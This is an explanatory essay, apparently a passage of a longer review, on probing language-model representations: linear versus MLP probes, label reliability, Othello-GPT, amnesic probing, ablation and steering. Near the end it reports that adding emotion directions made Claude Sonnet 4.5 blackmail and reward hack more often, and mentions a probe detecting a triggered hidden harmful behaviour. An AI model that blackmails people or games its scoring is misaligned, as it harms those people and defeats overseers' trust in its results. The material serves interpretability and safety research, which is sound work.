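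The scale on which people record their judgments can have a similar effect. Suppose a representation linearly encodes a normally distributed quantity, but the annotator records only whether it is positive, as 1 or −1. The best linear probe then has an R² of 2/π, or 0.64, while an MLP can reach 1.00. If the annotator instead uses a scale from 1 to 7 and each rating is equally common, the best linear R² is 0.92. In both cases the representation encodes the quantity linearly, and the MLP's gain arises because the scale compresses some differences and stretches others.

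A fine-grained scale with fixed ends can also be nonlinear in this way. On a scale from −5 to 5, an annotator who has already given one despairing sentence −4.8 has little room to score a much worse one lower. Zhao's scores use this range, and their variance is about 8.4, close to the 8.3 of scores spread evenly across it.

This similarity allows a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that the scores are spread evenly and rise steadily with a normally distributed quantity, and that a linear function of the representation explains a share ρ of that quantity's variance, with normally distributed error. The best linear R² and the R² after bending the linear prediction to fit the scale are

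linear R² = 3ρ/π

R² after bending = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

For bge, a ridge R² of 0.791 gives ρ = 0.83, and bending the prediction would raise R² to 0.816. The estimated gain is therefore 0.025, and the actual gain is 0.029. Averaged over all five representations, the estimated gain is 0.020 and the actual gain is 0.026. A bent scale could therefore explain most of the gain without any nonlinear encoding, but the estimate assumes a normal distribution, which may not hold for sentences written to fit seven tiers.

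The tier results are consistent with this explanation. A steadily rising curve leaves the order of the sentences unchanged, and logistic regression can place the boundaries between tiers anywhere along a line. If such a curve is the only nonlinearity, an MLP should beat ridge regression at predicting the score but have no advantage over logistic regression at predicting the tier. The results for the four sentence-embedding models roughly fit this pattern.

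Qwen2.5 is the exception. Its ridge R² is almost as high as bge's, but its logistic accuracy is 0.114 lower, and the MLP recovers 0.074 of that. Zhao suggests that Qwen2.5's activations encode the continuous score more clearly than the borders between tiers. Another possible cause is a penalty too strong for its low-variance activations, as suggested earlier for its ridge probe. Such a penalty tends to make a probe predict the most common tiers, which may also be why Qwen2.5's weighted F1 (0.568) is well below its accuracy.

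### What both probes still miss

Whether noise accounts for the remaining error depends on the ceiling. Suppose a linear probe has an R² of 0.62 and an MLP has 0.66:

| Reliability of the labels | Linear R² as a share of the ceiling | MLP R² as a share of the ceiling | R² still missing with the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 91% | 97% | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 69% | 73% | 0.24 |

If the reliability is 0.68, noise accounts for nearly all the variance the MLP leaves unexplained. The gain of 0.04 is two thirds of the gap between the linear probe and the ceiling, so a nonlinear relation would be the main reason for that gap. If the reliability is 0.90, the gain is only a seventh of the gap, and most of the gap must have another cause, such as too few training examples or information missing from the representation.

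Both reliabilities are realistic for ratings of emotion, which researchers often collect for valence (how positive the emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much the person feels in control). *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* (2020) reports correlations between two separate studies' ratings of the same 1,032 English words of 0.95 for valence, 0.76 for arousal and 0.79 for dominance. Ratings of longer texts can be much noisier. In *LitArc-Bench* (2026), where readers rated successive segments of texts, the median reliability of the average rating was 0.53 for valence, 0.26 for arousal and 0.35 for dominance. An R² of 0.50 for valence would be close to the ceiling on those texts, but only slightly more than half the ceiling on single words.

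For Zhao's labels, the ceiling is the single annotator's self-consistency, which is unknown. The MLP on Qwen2.5 would fall only 0.03 short of a ceiling of 0.85, but it would fall 0.13 short of a ceiling of 0.95, a gap several times the nonlinear gain.

### Checks that separate the explanations

An experimenter who finds a small gain can narrow down its cause with five checks, starting with the cheapest:

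1. Retune the linear probe. Standardize the coordinates, choose λ inside the training data of each split, and see how much of the gain remains.
2. Compare the probes on the same splits. Average the MLP over several seeds and give the gain a corrected confidence interval.
3. Pass the linear prediction through a one-dimensional curve, and compare the result with the MLP.
4. Ask new raters to label some of the test sentences, and score the trained probes against the new labels.
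5. Fit a quadratic probe, preferably one with few parameters.

Retuning the linear probe comes first because it can remove the whole gain. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues described earlier, tuning the penalty of a logistic probe erased a nonlinear advantage of 2.8 percentage points.

For the third check, the experimenter fits a flexible curve, such as a cubic, that predicts the label from the linear probe's output. The outputs used to fit the curve should come from cross-validation within the training data, because a linear probe predicts the labels of its own training sentences more accurately than those of new sentences. The curve's only input is one number per sentence, so it can correct for a nonlinear relationship between the probe's output and the label, but it cannot add information from other directions in the representation.

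Two examples show how the curve separates these cases. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal coordinates. The labels x₁ + 0.3(x₁² − 1) and x₁ + 0.3(x₂² − 1) both give a linear R² of 0.85 and an MLP R² of up to 1.00. For both labels, the linear prediction is proportional to x₁. A curve fitted to that prediction recovers the whole gain for the first label but none of it for the second, because the part missing from the second depends only on x₂. If a curve raised Zhao's ridge R² for bge from 0.79 to about 0.82, we would not need a second direction to explain the result.

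Labels from a second annotator can help show whether the gain comes from the first annotator's habits. In the example with the word "never", suppose the second annotator has an unrelated habit that affects the labels equally strongly. The linear probe trained on the first annotator's labels still has an R² of 0.70 against the second's. The MLP's R² falls from 0.80 to 0.60 because it has learned the first annotator's habit, which adds error on the new labels, so the gain changes from 0.10 to −0.10. If the gain came from a nonlinear relation to states of mind instead, it would remain on the second annotator's labels. This check misses any habit that both annotators share.

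A quadratic probe can detect a label that depends on whether two features agree, but it can miss other nonlinear relations. For example, when the label is the sign of a normally distributed quantity x with mean zero, adding x² to a linear probe leaves R² at 0.64, because x² is the same for x and −x while the label changes sign. If an MLP beats the linear probe but a quadratic probe doesn't, one possible reason is that the label is an S-shaped function of a feature.

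### Gains close to zero

For the places and dates described above, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, compared linear and MLP probes. Their MLPs had 256 hidden units, and they tuned the ridge penalty by cross-validation. The table gives the MLP's R² minus the linear probe's, at a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model:

| Model | World places | US places | New York City places | Historical figures | Entertainment | News headlines |
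|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.016 | 0.020 | −0.015 | −0.010 | −0.042 | −0.097 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.020 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.015 | 0.005 | −0.047 | 0.004 | −0.001 | −0.007 |

The gain is positive in nine comparisons and negative in nine, and averages −0.007. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that both are linearly decodable. The high linear R² values for most of the datasets directly support the claim about decodability. The lack of a gain is weaker evidence. An MLP can reproduce a linear probe almost exactly, so when its R² is 0.097 lower, as for the headlines with Llama-2-7B, it has trained badly and might also have missed a nonlinear relation.

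World places is the only dataset where the MLP gives a clear gain for all three models. Rater noise cannot be the cause, since the labels are geographical coordinates. The MLP may be better at sorting places into countries, which is enough for a very high R² on these data.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They used four language models and trained the probes only on textbook prose, then tested them on four writing styles, from textbook prose to clinical notes. An MLP probe with 128 hidden units had an AUC 0.037 higher on average than a logistic probe. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 model-style combinations, and they concluded that the MLP extracted no meaningful additional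 signal.

The overlapping intervals only weakly support that conclusion. The test set had only 100 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and the logistic probe's intervals on the textbook style extend about 0.06 to each side. Two intervals of that width would overlap even if the MLP were 0.11 better. A paired comparison on the same questions would be far more sensitive. Mishra and colleagues report a drop of 0.031 on unfamiliar medical specialties as a finding, and the average gain is slightly larger than that.

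Applying an increasing curve to the linear probe's outputs cannot explain this gain, because it leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The gain more likely comes from how the linear probe was fitted. Mishra and colleagues did not tune its penalty, and they also tried a simpler linear probe, which uses the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect answers as its direction. On clinical notes, this simpler probe's average AUC was 0.070 higher than the logistic probe's, a larger improvement than the MLP's average gain. However, they chose the layer by the logistic probe's test score and used the same layer for the MLP, which favors the logistic probe.

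### Gains on human ratings

The gain is larger and more consistent for ratings of single words and short phrases. Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, fitted linear and MLP probes to 12 embedding models. They tuned both types of probe and kept words with similar meanings on the same side of the split for the two lexicons. NRC-VAD contains valence, arousal and dominance scores for about 55,000 English words and phrases, and NRC-EIL contains the intensity of eight emotions for almost 6,000 words. GoEmotions consists of over 54,000 Reddit comments, which they sorted into seven classes. The gains are in R² for the two lexicons and in macro F1 for the comments:

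| Dataset | Average gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-VAD | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| NRC-EIL | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.048 |
| GoEmotions | 0.009 | −0.023 | 0.028 |

On NRC-VAD, the MLP beats the linear probe for every embedding model. For the best model, KaLM v2, the linear probe has an R² of 0.637 and the MLP has 0.677. Nonlinear predictors do not always beat the linear probe, however. On the same embeddings, a nearest-neighbour method has an R² of 0.591 and XGBoost has 0.630.

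Random noise cannot have produced such a consistent gain with tuned probes and a large test set, but it could account for part of the error that both probes leave. If NRC-VAD were only as reliable as the agreement between the two English lexicons mentioned above, the ceiling on R² would average about 0.84 over the three scales. The linear probe would then fall 0.20 short of the ceiling, and the MLP would close a fifth of that gap. If the reliability were higher, the MLP would close a smaller fraction. Noise could explain nearly all of the MLP's remaining error only if the reliability were close to 0.68, which is lower than for any of the three scales in that comparison.

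The way the ratings were made may explain some of the gain. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) reports that annotators for the original version of NRC-VAD saw four words at a time and chose the highest and lowest on each scale. These choices were then combined into scores between 0 and 1. A word that is always chosen as the highest can't score any higher, however extreme it is, so the ends of the scale are compressed. The formulas for evenly spread scores give a gain of 0.012 at a linear R² of 0.637, so compression of this kind would account for less than a third of KaLM v2's gain of 0.040.

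As in Zhao's study, the MLP has a clearer advantage on numerical scores than on classes. The comparison is less clean here because the numerical scores are for words, the classes are for whole comments, and the two tasks use different metrics. On the comments, the MLP trails the linear probe by the most with KaLM v2, where its macro F1 is 0.565 and the linear probe's is 0.588.

### Gains on labels without raters

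The labels in the bioacoustic study by Nolasco and colleagues are 88 acoustic features, such as loudness and pitch, that the openSMILE software computes from each recording, so no person rated the sounds. Across six models and 34,054 recordings, an MLP raised the average R² for a type of feature by at most 0.08. Gains at least as large as Zhao's can therefore occur without rater noise.

They suggest that the gain may be small because an MLP with one hidden layer is too shallow for features that are deeply entangled in the embeddings. Testing this would require a deeper probe, and their remaining analyses use only linear probes. The small gain is equally compatible with the embeddings encoding what they retain in a mostly linear form. Averaging over time may also have removed some of the information.

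Labels from software can still be wrong. Nolasco and colleagues note that this set of features is optimized for human speech, and that unreliable pitch measurements could be one reason pitch has the lowest R², at 0.33. These errors depend on the recording, so a flexible probe could learn to predict some of them. Many acoustic features also have skewed distributions, and standardizing a feature leaves its skew unchanged. Fitting a curve from the linear probe's predictions to the labels would show how much of the gain comes from the features' scales.

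### A gain that is larger on random labels

Memorization is another possible source of a gain when the same words occur in training and test data. Li and Subramani measured this with a "linear separability gap", the selectivity of the MLP minus the selectivity of the linear probe. Rearranging the terms gives

gap = nonlinear gain on the real labels − nonlinear gain on the control task

A negative gap means that the MLP's extra capacity helped more with random labels than with real ones. The probes predicted each word's lexeme (the base form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The gap was consistently negative for lexemes, although the MLP was slightly more accurate than the linear probe at most layers. For inflection, the gap was negative on average but varied much more. The researchers conclude that part of what the MLP added for lexemes was memorization.

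A larger gain on the control task than on the real labels is a good reason to distrust a small gain, but it doesn't show that the gain on the real labels came from memorizing. The linear probe's accuracy for inflection in English was already between about 0.9 and 1.0, which left little room for improvement, while the control task usually has more. If an MLP raised accuracy from 0.95 to 0.97 on the real labels and from 0.45 to 0.60 on the control task, the gain on the real labels would be 0.13 smaller than the gain on the control task, even if none of it came from memorizing.

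The lexeme task also resembles its control task. A word form such as "walked" nearly always has the same lexeme, so a probe can do well by memorizing the label for each form. The control task requires the same memorization, and selectivity for lexemes was close to zero for both types of probe.

### A gain that disappears when the labels change

The largest nonlinear gain among these studies comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. On the model trained with random legal moves, the lowest error at any layer was 20.4 per cent for the linear probe and 1.7 per cent for the MLP. On an untrained copy, the corresponding errors were 26.7 and 25.4 per cent. Since the MLP gained almost nothing on the untrained network, its capacity alone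 could not explain its success on the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and changed the labels. They described each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. These are the accuracies at the best layer:

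| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A product explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let s be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. With black as 1 and white as −1, the colour of a disc is

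c = m × s

"Mine" means the colour of the player to move, so a direction that encodes m points towards black on half of the turns and towards white on the other half. A linear probe for colour therefore has no fixed direction to use, even if the activations also encode s linearly, but an MLP can combine m and s to recover the colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe with the relative labels succeeds even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

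Both findings about the activations are correct. The activations are related nonlinearly to colour and linearly to ownership, so the gain from a nonlinear probe depends on the labels as well as the representation.

Recoding worked in Othello because the game's rules made an alternative label obvious, and a program could compute it exactly. A state-of-mind score has no such obvious alternative. The experimenter could try a few transformations, such as replacing the scores with their ranks, but should choose among them using only the training data. Searching many recodings for the one that a linear probe fits best is a kind of nonlinear fitting.

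### A gain that comes from a product

Lee and Kondor deliberately chose a task that needs a nonlinear probe. Given a subject from one sentence and a verb from another, the probe had to predict whether they agree in number. They agree when both are singular or both are plural, so the label depends on a product of two features.

They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores for each pair. They then compared three ways of combining the scores. The simplest was a linear probe, and the most flexible was a full quadratic probe with every square and product of two scores. The third was a "rank-1" quadratic probe, which contains a single product of two weighted sums:

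f(x) = (v₁·x + b₁)(v₂·x + b₂) + w·x + c

Here x is the list of 60 scores, and the probe learns all the weights and constants. The results in AUC for three sizes of the Pythia language model were:

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 0.168 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.190 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.200 |

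The gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points is much larger than seeds or splits would plausibly cause, and the standard deviations over ten resamples are at most 0.005 for these two probes. The linear probe still scores above 0.5, probably because singular words are more common than plural ones. If most verbs are singular, a singular subject makes agreement more likely.

Products also occur in more practical tasks. Lee and Kondor combined a score for how risky a request was with a score for whether the model refused it, to detect when the model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.906 and the rank-1 quadratic probe 0.976. As in Othello, different labels would remove the need for a product, since risk and refusal can be predicted separately.

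The full quadratic probe can compute everything the rank-1 probe can, yet its AUC for agreement is 7 to 9 points lower. It has 1,891 coefficients, compared with 183 for the rank-1 probe, and it overfitted, with a training AUC of at least 0.995 on every model. The full quadratic probe alone would have shown about half of the real gain on the smallest model. Zhao's MLP for the tiers has 107,143 parameters on all-mpnet-base-v2 and only 509 training sentences, so its lack of a gain is weak evidence that the tiers have no nonlinear structure. A rank-1 quadratic probe, with about 2,300 parameters per output, would be a better test.

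## Whether the model uses what the probe decodes

A high probing score is not evidence that the model uses the decoded information, although Belinkov notes that early probing researchers largely assumed it did.

The model may use something correlated with the label rather than the label itself. For example, a probe could decode a state-of-mind score from a language model that tracks vocabulary to predict the next word, even if no layer used the score. The model may also carry information without using it. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the information in a word's embedding stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

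A probe can be a useful detector even if the model doesn't use the information it decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a linear probe that detects when a model with a hidden harmful behaviour has been triggered, with an AUC above 0.99. To learn whether the model uses the information, an experimenter has to change the model's training or its activations.

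### Encoding tense without needing it

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They restricted the training data to the 69,652 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because every pair had the same tense, tense alone could not help a model choose among the three answers.

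They trained sentence encoders on these pairs and, separately, on an equally large sample of the full dataset. They then froze both versions and trained an MLP probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. They repeated the experiment for subject number and object number (singular or plural). The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50 per cent.

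| Property | Ordinary training | Training with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Holding the property constant lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.8 points across all four encoders and three properties. The probes could not have succeeded by memorizing words, because the words that carried the property differed between training and test sentences.

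Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors used to initialize the encoders. When the same recurrent network was initialized with random word vectors and trained on the ordinary inference task, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, so the task itself had contributed little of what the probe decoded.

The control was imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues identified tense with a parser, whose labels matched the standard ones for only 89 per cent of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. Other verbs in a sentence could also vary in tense, so a model might still have gained a little from tracking it. But if probe accuracy depended on how useful a property was in training, it should have fallen by much more than a point.

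### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's representations and measuring how much worse the model became at its own task. They applied this method to BERT, which predicts words.

To remove part of speech, for example, they trained a linear classifier to predict it and projected the vectors to remove the directions the classifier used. They repeated this with new classifiers until one was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common class. They then passed the altered vectors from BERT's last layer to the part of the model that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

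BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal, because the word itself was visible in the input. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
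| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe on BERT's representations can find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 4. This is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

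The result for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, shows why the random control matters. Removing this information caused the largest drop, 87 points, but it also removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random directions caused a drop only 5 points smaller. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, but only those 5 points are specific to it.

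They also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7 per cent for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8 per cent. Removing the dependency labels evidently destroyed other information too.

The result for phrase boundaries is less clear when the word BERT has to predict is masked, as in its training. In that condition, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.1 points more, respectively, than removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when predicting masked words.

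Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) between how well a probe decodes a property and how much that property affects the model's output. With only six properties, a rank correlation must be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. But the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that a high probe score does not guarantee a large effect on the output.

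Other decodable properties do affect the model's behavior. Belinkov describes an earlier study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The adjustment had little effect on the model's overall performance, but improved it on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. A model can use some decodable properties and not others, so the two studies are compatible, although Belinkov presents their conclusions as contrary.

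### Ablating the state-of-mind direction

Directional ablation is a simpler relative of amnesic probing that removes only one direction. For a numerical score, it works as follows:

1. Fit a ridge probe and take its list of weights w.
2. Divide w by its length to get a direction ŵ of length 1.
3. For each representation x, compute x·ŵ, its position along that direction.
4. Subtract this component: x′ = x − (x·ŵ)ŵ.
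5. Fit a new probe to the altered representations and score it on test examples.

For example, let w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1). The length of w is 5, so ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and x·ŵ = 2. Subtracting 2ŵ leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6), and the weighted sum w·x′ is zero. The old probe would now make the same prediction for every sentence, so the experimenter has to fit a new one to see what information is left.

Zhao applied this to all five representations:

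| Representation | Ridge R² before | Ridge R² after | MLP R² after | Tier F1 before | Tier F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.791 | 0.499 | 0.550 | 0.712 | 0.673 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.743 | 0.400 | 0.489 | 0.705 | 0.655 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.634 | 0.262 | 0.352 | 0.652 | 0.596 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.758 | 0.439 | 0.521 | 0.704 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, layer 24 | 0.781 | 0.273 | 0.282 | 0.568 | 0.499 |

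The tier figures are weighted F1 for logistic regression. As a control, Zhao removed a direction learned from shuffled scores, which left bge's ridge R² at 0.789. The large drops are therefore specific to the score direction, although that direction accounts for only 3.6 per cent of the variance in bge's vectors. Zhao seems to have fitted the score direction to all 636 sentences, including those later used for testing, which may exaggerate the drops somewhat.

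The tier probe loses much less than the score probe. This supports the earlier suggestion that the tier probe also uses differences between sentences that do not lie along the main scale.

The R² left after ablation depends on which direction the experimenter removes, so bge's remaining R² of 0.499 does not show that the score needs several directions. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.7, and the score equals the first coordinate. An unpenalized linear probe has w = (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves the second coordinate, and a new probe can still reach an R² of 0.49 from it. Removing the direction (1, 0.7), which lists each coordinate's covariance with the score, would leave nothing for a linear probe to find. For a single numerical score, removing the covariance direction always removes all linear information about the score from the data used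 to compute that direction.

Zhao's ablation is good evidence about where the score information lies in the representations, but not that a model uses it, because Zhao measured the effect on new probes rather than on any model's output. The four sentence-embedding models don't generate text, so the nearest equivalent to measuring a change in text would be to test whether ablation changes which sentences a search system returns as most similar.

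Qwen2.5 does generate text, so an experimenter could test whether it uses the probe's direction by removing that direction at layer 24 while the model runs, and comparing the effect on its next-word predictions with that of removing an unrelated direction. Barez and colleagues describe a related test called activation patching. Here, it would replace a despairing sentence's component along the probe's direction with that of a serene sentence. If the model's continuation then became more serene, the component would contain information that the model can use.

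### What linear removal leaves behind

A model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could use information that no linear probe can find. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) shows how much a linear removal can miss. The study probed neural networks that predict properties of molecules. To separate a molecule's geometry from its composition, Steier described the composition by the share of each of five elements and the number of atoms. Steier then used linear regression to predict each coordinate of the representation from these six numbers, and subtracted the predictions from the representation.

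The test was to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained of the representations. Ridge regression had an R² of about −0.003, as if all information about composition had been removed. Gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear method, reached an R² between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same data.

For example, suppose a composition value z is 0, 1 or 3, each equally common, and a coordinate of the representation equals z², so it is 0, 1 or 9. Subtracting the best linear prediction of the coordinate given z leaves residuals of 0.86, −1.29 and 0.43. These are uncorrelated with z, so a linear probe gets an R² of zero. But each value of z leaves a different residual, so a tree can recover z exactly.

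Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes after this kind of removal. That is sound advice for measuring how much geometric information a linear probe can read. But the trees were more useful for checking the removal itself, because they showed that the information about composition remained.

Zhao's data may show the same problem. On the four sentence-embedding models, the MLP's R² was on average 0.022 higher than ridge regression's before ablation and 0.078 higher after it, so removing the linear direction lowered the MLP's R² less than ridge regression's.

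If a model's output does not change after a property is linearly removed, the model may still be using a nonlinear trace of that property. Barez and colleagues add that the model may have redundant copies of the information, or may reach the same output by another route. A change in output is also ambiguous, because the removal may have taken out something correlated with the label. Elazar and colleagues tried to address this problem by giving the labels back to the model.

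### Adding emotion directions to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Experimenters can also add a direction instead of removing it, a method called steering. At a chosen layer, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and then observe what the model does.

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues did this with emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They identified 171 directions, one for each emotion concept. To find each direction, they averaged the model's activations over short stories in which a character feels the emotion but the text does not name it, then subtracted components that also occur in neutral texts. The main axis of variation among the directions correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study and repeats part of it.

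Static embeddings can also recover emotions from stories of this kind, so these findings alone would not show that Claude uses the directions. The steering results are stronger evidence. Adding the directions changed the model's preferences and made it blackmail and reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored) more often. These experiments measured the model's own behaviour, which Zhao's ablation did not.

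It is less clear how far these results establish a causal role. Van der Ben and colleagues write in one place that the directions causally influence behaviour, and in another that the relation is "potentially causal". Steering shows that adding a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction when nobody adds it. Strong steering may also produce activations unlike any that the model normally produces. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can also affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway. It would be useful to also remove the directions during ordinary use and measure the same behaviours.

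It is also unclear what the directions represent. van der Ben and colleagues extracted emotion directions from two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each. Correlations with valence were high in both models, peaking at 0.76 and 0.83. The highest correlation with arousal in either model was 0.45 when the directions were extracted using Gemma's stories and 0.21 when they were extracted using Apertus's. The directions therefore depend partly on the texts used to find them. The replication did not include steering, so it supports the findings about geometry but leaves the effects on behaviour untested outside Claude.

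### What a failed probe can show

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, trained on this much data, did not decode the label. Barez and colleagues' list of inappropriate uses of probing includes concluding from low probe accuracy that the model does not encode a property.

Steier's study has an example of each limitation. The label was the gap between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals, which depends on both composition and geometry. For every network trained to predict energy, the ridge probes' R² was negative with 50 molecules and between 0.08 and 0.36 with 2,000.

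The type of probe mattered even more for one of these networks, ANI-2x. After an early version of the composition removal, ridge regression had an R² of 0.276 and an MLP had 0.784. With a later version, ridge regression reached 0.331, still less than half of the MLP's figure. Steier takes the difference as a sign that the network encodes rich geometric information nonlinearly. Some of the difference probably comes from composition instead, since composition alone explains 39 per cent of the variance in this label and nonlinear probes can recover it after a linear removal.

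A model may use a direction even when a probe fails. In Nadaf's experiments with function vectors, adding a vector could make a model perform a task even when a probe could not decode the right answer from the model's activations.
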